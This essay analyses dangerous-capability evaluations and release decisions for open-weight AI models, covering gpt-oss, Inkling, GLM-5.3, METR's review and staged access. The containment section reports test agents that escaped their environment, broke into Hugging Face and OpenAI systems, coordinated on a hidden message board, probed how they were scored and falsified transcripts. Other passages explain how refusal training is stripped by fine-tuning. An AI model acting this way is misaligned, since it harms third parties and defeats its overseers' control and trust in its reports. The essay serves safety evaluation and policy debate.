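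Whether a model's score looks alarming often depends on the human expert baseline it is compared with. OpenAI's baselines came from few people. Twelve scientists took TroubleshootingBench, and OpenAI used their 80th percentile score, 36.4%, as the expert baseline. That is close to the third-best score in the group, so replacing one or two of the scientists could have moved it noticeably.

Error bars matter more for a ceiling than for an ordinary comparison, because the top of the range is the worst case. The trained gpt-oss scored 28.2% on the 108 questions of ProtocolQA. If each question counts as one right or wrong answer, the usual 95% range extends up to about 37%, below the median expert's 42%. On TroubleshootingBench, it scored 25.7% on 52 questions, and the range extends up to about 38%, slightly above the expert mark. The uncertainty about that gap is probably smaller than this range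 suggests, because the experts answered the same questions and an unusually hard set would have lowered their scores too. Even so, the ProtocolQA result is much better evidence than the TroubleshootingBench result that the model fell short of experts.

Wallace and colleagues call the ranges for the hacking tests 95% confidence intervals, but according to a footnote they run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which covers 90%, so they are narrower than the label suggests. The method resamples the model's attempts at each challenge while keeping the challenges the same, so the ranges account for chance variation between attempts but not for which challenges OpenAI happened to collect.

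### What a fixed budget can buy

One way to make the assumptions about an attacker explicit is to set a budget and look for the highest score it can buy. Wei and colleagues did this in their $36 hacking experiment, which used a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model and eight hours on an H100 chip. They compared five ways to spend the money:

- more attempts at each challenge
- more steps in each attempt
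- letting the model revise its instructions after a failure
- fine-tuning the model on its own successes
- having the model redesign the procedure it follows

Letting the model revise its instructions produced the largest gain because this found solutions more efficiently than retrying with the same instructions. A pass@k score based only on such retries can therefore understate what the model could achieve for the same money.

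The best use of the money also depends on whether the attacker can reset the target and try again. If not, the attacker has to improve the model beforehand, which took more computing, so a small budget achieved less against live systems. Wei and colleagues recommend estimating risk separately for the two situations.

They ruled out outside help because they wanted to measure the risk from the model itself. A real attacker with $36 could use such help, so even this result is a lower bound for that budget. Fixed budgets still appeal to lawmakers. SB-1047, a vetoed California bill, would have covered modified versions of a model if the fine-tuning stayed within a set amount of computing.

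*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) plots scores against spending. It counts a Cybench challenge as solved at a given budget only if the model spent no more than that amount on it. Success on these attack challenges rose steadily with spending, while the strongest models came close to their best results on defensive investigations within about 20 tool calls. A curve still rising at the largest budget shows roughly how much a slightly larger budget would raise the score, but not where the ceiling is.

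OpenAI published nothing similar for its gpt-oss training. According to the model card, OpenAI left cost estimates to later work, so readers cannot tell how the scores would have changed with a tenth of the budget.

### Comparing a model with and without its safeguards

A smaller test can show how much a model's safeguards hide, without estimating everything an attacker could add. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, offer free software for this. They work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Their measure of a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" is

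E = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and hacking. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The safety gap is E for the model without safeguards minus E for the model as released.

The software finds the model's answer to a multiple-choice question by checking which of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability. A refusal therefore cannot hide the model's knowledge, and the two stay mostly separate in the results.

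Dombrowski and colleagues tested Meta's Llama-3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy in biology rose with model size from about 55% to about 85%. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, but it raised compliance from less than 5% in most of the released models to as much as 95%. For a model with 85% accuracy, accuracy multiplied by compliance would thus rise from about 0.04 at 5% compliance to about 0.81 at 95%.

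With safeguards in place, E stayed below 0.05 for nearly all the models, regardless of size. Without safeguards, E rose with model size. Someone who tested only the released versions would have concluded that the largest model was about as safe as the smallest. A set of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models showed the same pattern. Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign in material published by Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek that any of the three had tested its models with the safeguards removed.

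A model that knows nothing would score 0.25 on this measure if it complied with every request, because it can guess a quarter of the multiple-choice answers. The measure also assumes that a model is as good at dangerous questions as at the harmless ones in the accuracy test. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that it would overstate the danger if models do worse on dangerous questions. They also found that removing safeguards by fine-tuning lowered the quality of answers to trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points in most cases, a loss that did not show up in the multiple-choice scores.

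The toolkit mainly removes refusals, without trying to teach the model anything or giving it tools. This gives a developer with a modest budget a good rough measure of suppressed capability, but an attacker who can afford RL could start from there and elicit more.

### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

Before the release, OpenAI asked three outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang) to examine its method. It first showed them an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini, a closed model it had already tried the procedure on. The reviewers could also question OpenAI's researchers in a one-hour session. METR published its account in October 2025.

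METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. In METR's judgement, OpenAI carried out five of the six and partly addressed the other. Among other changes, these five led OpenAI to add training data that resembled ProtocolQA and to spell out its assumptions about attackers. METR was fairly generous in places. It had asked for charts of how biology and hacking scores change with more computing power, and it counted this as done even though it noted that OpenAI had provided them for only one test.

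By METR's table, OpenAI adopted eight of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR writes that OpenAI counted nine, perhaps because it included the one that METR considered only partly addressed. In the model card, OpenAI reports that it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all reviewers, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had called highly urgent. By METR's table, OpenAI adopted two of the six suggestions for extra tests and passed over more suggestions of this kind than of any other.

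OpenAI partly addressed METR's recommendation to set clear criteria separating acceptable from unacceptable results, such as which expert baselines a model would have to beat to count as High capability. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement based on test results, the likely threats and the available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose them, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. The model card describes the expert mark on TroubleshootingBench as an indicative threshold but does not explain how much weight it carries.

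This gap is serious because outsiders can judge whether OpenAI's training was thorough but can't check its conclusion that the result fell below the threshold. A company that keeps its thresholds private could also move them after seeing the scores. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but publishing the thresholds before testing would remove the doubt. As a compromise for cases where the tests keep changing, METR suggests that a company share its updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation.

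The review was also narrow. OpenAI did not ask METR to assess the model's overall abilities or to say whether releasing it was wise. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. It reports that it changed none of its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a comparison of the thresholds in the published paper with those in an earlier draft.

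Governments have begun to set requirements for this kind of work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices align with a California law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI still bases its management of the most serious risks on its own Preparedness Framework, so regulators have the same reason as METR to want to know where that framework's thresholds lie.

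### Containing the model under test

Evaluators have to build the worst-case model to estimate what it can do, so they also need to keep it from doing harm. OpenAI did not release the weights of the trained versions of gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues described the training only in outline. This keeps the most dangerous version away from attackers, but it also prevents other researchers from repeating the tests, which makes independent review more important.

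Keeping a model's weights private is not enough to prevent harm if the model can act outside its test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing test on which GLM-5.3 had improved so much. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had reduced the models' refusals and left out the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking, to estimate the most the models could do. The environment gave the models no direct internet access, but they got online and broke into Hugging Face.

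OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them set up a shared message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. It also found that about 700 took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how ExploitGym scored their work.

Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some turned to riskier methods the longer they worked. This is a problem for evaluators, who use very hard tasks and long working times to estimate a ceiling.

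The incident also showed how badly a test score can understate or overstate ability. Breaking into Hugging Face was probably the most impressive hacking in the evaluation, but it did not raise the agents' scores. The agents also achieved things together that they could not have done alone, which would not show up in a test that keeps every agent separate. Many had found a way to produce correct answers without solving their tasks, but they held back because they believed the scorer would check how they got the answers. METR understands that OpenAI had not included that check, so the cheating could have raised their scores.

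Reading the transcripts would have caught much of this, but transcripts are not fully reliable either. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

METR has good evidence of what the agents did but weaker evidence of why they did it. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. This was too many to read themselves, so they relied heavily on other AI agents, which were often unreliable. The researchers concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not examine the agents' earlier behaviour in training or later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing.

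Evaluators can contain a model without lowering the estimate of its ability much. A separate program can watch the model and alert staff without changing its skill, whereas restoring refusals would hide the ability they want to measure. OpenAI had such monitors but did not run them on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

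An alert helps only if somebody acts on it. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI did not begin to stop the ExploitGym runs until 19 July.

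OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model mainly responsible, which it had never planned to release. By late August it had started moving risky work into more isolated environments and had added controls meant to stop a single breach from opening a path to the internet. It also required monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when that model used tools in RL training or evaluation. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

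SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI had also paused RL for two weeks on models meant for release, partly because tests indicated that its upcoming Astra model might reach Critical capability in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at the Critical level needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Requiring safeguards during development makes sense after July, when a model that OpenAI never meant to release did the most damage.

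OpenAI expects open-weight models to reach similar abilities soon. Anyone who tests one that strong will face the same problem, often with a much smaller security team. A university group that removes such a model's refusals and gives it hacking exercises would repeat the conditions of the July evaluation, and would need to isolate and monitor the model at least as carefully as OpenAI now does.

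## What should the results decide about releasing weights?

A developer that knows roughly what an attacker could get from its model still has to decide how much danger is acceptable. It can consider marginal risk, which is what the release adds to existing dangers, or absolute risk, which is the danger the model would pose regardless of what else is available. OpenAI and Thinking Machines have both emphasized marginal risk. That is reasonable while open-weight models can do little serious harm, but the small risks added by each release can accumulate into a serious one. A developer should therefore also set an absolute limit and apply it to a version of the model without refusals, since an attacker will remove them.

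### How small steps add up

The argument for focusing on marginal risk is that if an attacker can already download an equally useful model, withholding another one deprives honest users of it and barely hinders the attacker. Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier models because a developer can do so little once the weights are out. That reasoning is slightly odd, because being unable to intervene later is also a good reason to worry about absolute risk.

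Suppose that a model scoring 60 on some hacking test would let an unskilled person do serious damage, and that the best open-weight model scores 40. Developers agree to release a model only if it scores no more than five points above the best one already available. Five releases follow:

| Release | Score | Gain over the best available model | Within the five-point rule? | Below 60? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
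| A | 44 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 49 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 53 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 58 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| E | 62 | 4 | Yes | No |

Nobody broke the rule, but the best available score rose by 22 points and passed the danger mark. Nobody can recall E, and the rule now allows the next developer to release a model that scores up to 67. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach High or Critical capability in this way, without any single large jump. They recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

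Measurement error makes the problem worse. Some of OpenAI's tests had margins of error of several points, so a developer could truthfully report that a four-point gain was not statistically significant, and so could each of the next four developers. The rule also lets the least careful developer raise the baseline for everyone with one reckless release.

The actual steps in hacking ability have been larger than the ones in this example. The best open-weight score on ExploitBench was 24% in June 2026, with GLM-5.2. Kimi K3, which CAISI found had overtaken GLM-5.2, raised it to 32%, and GLM-5.3 raised it to 54% in August.

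The release of GLM-5.3 weakens the argument that alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, bases that argument on tests of Kimi K3 by the American and British institutes in July. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models with their safeguards off achieved it on an average of 20. But by the end of August anyone could download GLM-5.3, which built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, close to the 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Donweb's article on GLM-5.3.

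A partial remedy would be to compare each new model with the best open-weight model from a fixed date, such as a year earlier, so that small gains add up. Release E would then be 22 points above the baseline instead of four. This would catch a gradual rise, but it would not establish how much capability is too much.

An absolute limit also has problems. It could block a release that would change nothing because people can already download an equally dangerous model. It is hard to set because most tests measure only proxies for harm. A developer can also keep its limit private, as OpenAI did when METR pressed for its thresholds.

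### The decision to release gpt-oss

OpenAI looked at both kinds of risk. On absolute risk, the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss stayed below High capability in biology and hacking, and below o3 on most tests. On marginal risk, it was at most slightly ahead of rival open-weight models in biology. Wallace and colleagues report that these findings contributed to the decision to release the model, which also depended on the likely threats and the available safeguards.

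The absolute result was probably the more important of the two. OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before the company releases a model with High capability. If the result had been at the High level, OpenAI could hardly have counted gpt-oss's refusals as adequate, because its researchers had just shown that they could remove nearly all of them. It would have had very little else to cite as a safeguard.

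OpenAI gave the extra training and a browser to gpt-oss but not to the three rival Chinese models, so the marginal comparison makes gpt-oss appear to add more risk than it does.

The effect could be large. On the Tacit Knowledge test, the trained gpt-oss scored 75.7% and Kimi K2 scored 74.6%. A browser and practice using it had raised gpt-oss's score by 8.4 points. If Kimi K2 had gained as much, it would have scored about 83%, well ahead of gpt-oss and above the experts' consensus score of 80%. This figure is only an illustration, because nobody ran that experiment.

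This bias errs on the side of caution when the question is only whether gpt-oss made things worse. As Wallace and colleagues point out, a rival that beats gpt-oss despite the handicap must really be stronger. The same omission is less reassuring about absolute risk, because it leaves the worst-case abilities of three widely available models unknown. The most capable open-weight models may already have been more dangerous than OpenAI's charts suggest.

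The bias would also reverse if a developer compared its new model, with refusals intact, to a rival that somebody had trained to bring out dangerous capabilities. The new model would then look harmless by comparison. Any developer relying on marginal risk should give both models the same training and tools, or at least ensure that any disadvantage falls on the competitor's model.

OpenAI did not expect this reasoning to hold indefinitely. Wallace and colleagues write that even small open-weight models may reach High capability if progress continues. They suggest that safe releases would then require ways to stop people training a model towards certain tasks, and more investment in society's defences against biological and hacking threats. Since then, outside testers have broken most of the safeguards against such training that they have tested, so investing in society's defences looks more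 dependable for now.

### What Thinking Machines tested before releasing Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling, a large open-weight model that accepts text, images and audio, on 15 July 2026. The company describes three kinds of safety testing for Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small: internal tests, tests by four outside organisations, and a study in which the company fine-tuned the models to comply with harmful requests. FAR.AI, one of the outside organisations, tried to elicit dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects.

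The company found that the helpful-only versions gave attackers no useful help beyond what comparable open-weight models already offered, and concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk. It also stated that refusals cannot count as a durable safeguard in an open-weight model. This is the right starting point, and many earlier releases lacked it. Wallace and colleagues had criticised recent developers for estimating harm from how often the released version refused.

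The conclusion about marginal risk is plausible, because Inkling was not the strongest open-weight model of its time. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports a score of 63.8% on Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of general computer work, compared with 82.7% for GLM-5.2, released a month earlier. An attacker looking for a capable agent already had a better choice. Inkling is also awkward to run, since even its compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes of processor memory, while gpt-oss-120b fits in 80.

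But outsiders have little to check. Thinking Machines published no scores for the helpful-only versions, and did not say whether it had also removed refusals from the comparison models. The only safety figures in its model card come from two benchmarks that measure refusals, which the company says nobody should rely on. On one of them, StrongREJECT, all nine models in the table score between 98.0% and 99.8%. The nine include GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5, which differ greatly in what they can do, so the scores are almost no help in judging the risk of publishing their weights.

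The company also describes training the model to comply, not using RL to make it as dangerous as possible. This may not have mattered much in biology, since OpenAI's extra biology training added less than five points on every test once gpt-oss would comply and could browse. It could matter a great deal in hacking, because more post-training on the same base model more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score, a gain that testing a helpful-only version of GLM-5.2 would not have revealed. Inkling's tests are therefore good evidence about an attacker who only removes refusals, but weak evidence about one who can afford a serious training run.

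Thinking Machines writes that finding no advance on the dangerous-capability frontier is "important but not sufficient", and that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to that frontier. It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, might make existing dangers easier to exploit. These checks are sensible because a model that is more convenient to use can add risk even if it doesn't score higher.

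### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai had a harder decision, because GLM-5.3 clearly advanced the open-weight frontier in hacking. When the company announced the model on 14 August 2026, it held back the weights for two weeks of further safety work and gave selected security partners early access. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for delaying an open release, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

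The same article lists three safeguards: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai can run the screening and monitoring on its own service, but a downloaded copy keeps only the refusal training, which further training can remove. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. That restriction can work on a hosted service, but not on a file that anybody can copy and alter. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it would lose control over how people modified and used the model.

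The weights became available on 28 August. Under the licence, companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a security review before offering the model as a service, according to Ifeng's report on GLM-5.3. Everyone else may run it, fine-tune it and use it commercially without one. The rule may make a few very large providers more careful, but it is unlikely to deter an attacker.

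A month later, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Irregular's results were similar, with GLM-5.3 refusing none of 13 simulated attacks. CAISI had already warned in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

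The comparison with Claude is less informative than it looks because Anthropic can also screen requests to Claude with separate programs. Some of the gap therefore reflects the difference between closed and open models, and better refusal training would not have removed that part.

Most of the added risk from GLM-5.3 comes from publishing the weights of a model this capable. Fasano and colleagues conclude that its lax safeguards significantly increase the hacking capability available to malicious people, but this seems to overstate the role of the safeguards. If GLM-5.3 had refused every harmful request, somebody would probably have published a version without refusals soon afterwards, as people have done with thousands of other models. Weak refusals do save an unskilled attacker the trouble of finding such a version.

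Whether two weeks was long enough depends on what defenders could do in that time. Defenders in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme of limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. They had about four months before a model with comparable abilities became freely available. Two weeks allows much less, since attackers can exploit a flaw until somebody fixes it and users install the update. Z.ai's partners could at least start looking for vulnerabilities, and Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

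### What open models are good for

Publishing weights has substantial benefits, including for defenders. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents because the guardrails on American frontier models had blocked its requests. Studying an attack can look much like preparing one, and a defender in a hurry cannot wait for a provider to correct the mistake. Z.ai also claims, by its own count, that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and that over 1,000 of the total were critical or high in severity.

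Researchers need the weights too. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow refusal training is by examining and altering open models. Hossain and colleagues could not have compared nine kinds of tampering on 21 models if the developers had kept all of those models private. Businesses value open models because they can run them on their own machines, adapt them, and usually pay less, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). In the same article, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power.

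People on both sides of this debate have commercial interests in it. The article contrasts Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants more American open models, with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who favours caution. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. OpenAI also sells access to closed models, and its president, Greg Brockman, warned after GLM-5.3's launch that open-weight models with leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". These interests are a reason to prefer evidence from governments and independent testers, though they don't make the companies' arguments wrong.

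There is little evidence of actual harm so far. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says that by 6 October, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Donweb's article on GLM-5.3 reports his view that this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but victims often do not know which tools an attacker used, and a careful operation can take longer than a month to prepare or discover. The concern is also not purely theoretical, since researchers at the security company Dream had already found open-source AI agents being used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government in August.

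Some commentators think the argument about releases no longer matters. According to a commentary in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, efforts to keep dangerous models from bad actors are "an unwinnable battle", and governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a Mythos-level model at home, mainly by improving the security of public and private computer systems.

The advice to strengthen defences is good whatever developers decide. It is weaker as an argument against restraint, because a delay can be worthwhile even if it only postpones the problem. AISI found that the leading open models trailed the leading closed ones in hacking ability by six to ten months through most of 2025, and that the gap had since narrowed to four to seven months. During that time, defenders can use the stronger closed models before attackers have an open equivalent, and every release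 that advances the open frontier shortens it. The argument also fits hacking better than biology, because a software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer.

### Opening access in stages

Staged access is meant to provide many of these benefits before the developer makes the irreversible decision to publish the weights. Thinking Machines proposes starting with a small group of defenders who can query the model but not alter it. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune it on the company's servers, and vetted safety researchers could examine its internal workings. The public would get monitored access before the developer considered publishing the weights. At each stage, the developer would look for misuse and for weaknesses that need fixing, and could stop or return to an earlier stage.

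The approach resembles a common practice in computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer privately and allows time for a repair before announcing it. Fine-tuning access can also help defenders. The winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, an American government competition, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software vulnerabilities.

Each wider stage also lets in more people who might misuse the model, as Thinking Machines acknowledges. Vetting is slow and can exclude small organisations, and a hosted service does not suit a company that cannot send its data elsewhere. A provider can still refuse a legitimate request, as Hugging Face discovered. Programmes for verified defenders would help with that, but only if defenders have joined before an emergency.

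Delaying a release is worth these drawbacks when a model's worst-case results are near an absolute limit, because a mistaken delay is far easier to correct than a mistaken release. If a developer holds back a harmless model for three months, users go without some uses for that time but can still get the weights afterwards. If it releases a dangerous model, it cannot get the copies back, whatever it learns in the next three months. A developer has much less reason to wait when the results are far below the limit, as they were for gpt-oss.

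Staged access only delays a release unless the developer is willing to stop. Before it had finished its assessments, Z.ai announced that it would release the weights in about two weeks, which left it little room to act on a bad result. Thinking Machines writes that its stages need not end with open weights, but it has not yet specified what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what rise in capability would halt the process. It has promised a more detailed framework. A useful framework would name the tests, the training an attacker is assumed to apply to the model, and the scores that would keep the weights private. The company would publish it before it had a model it was eager to release.
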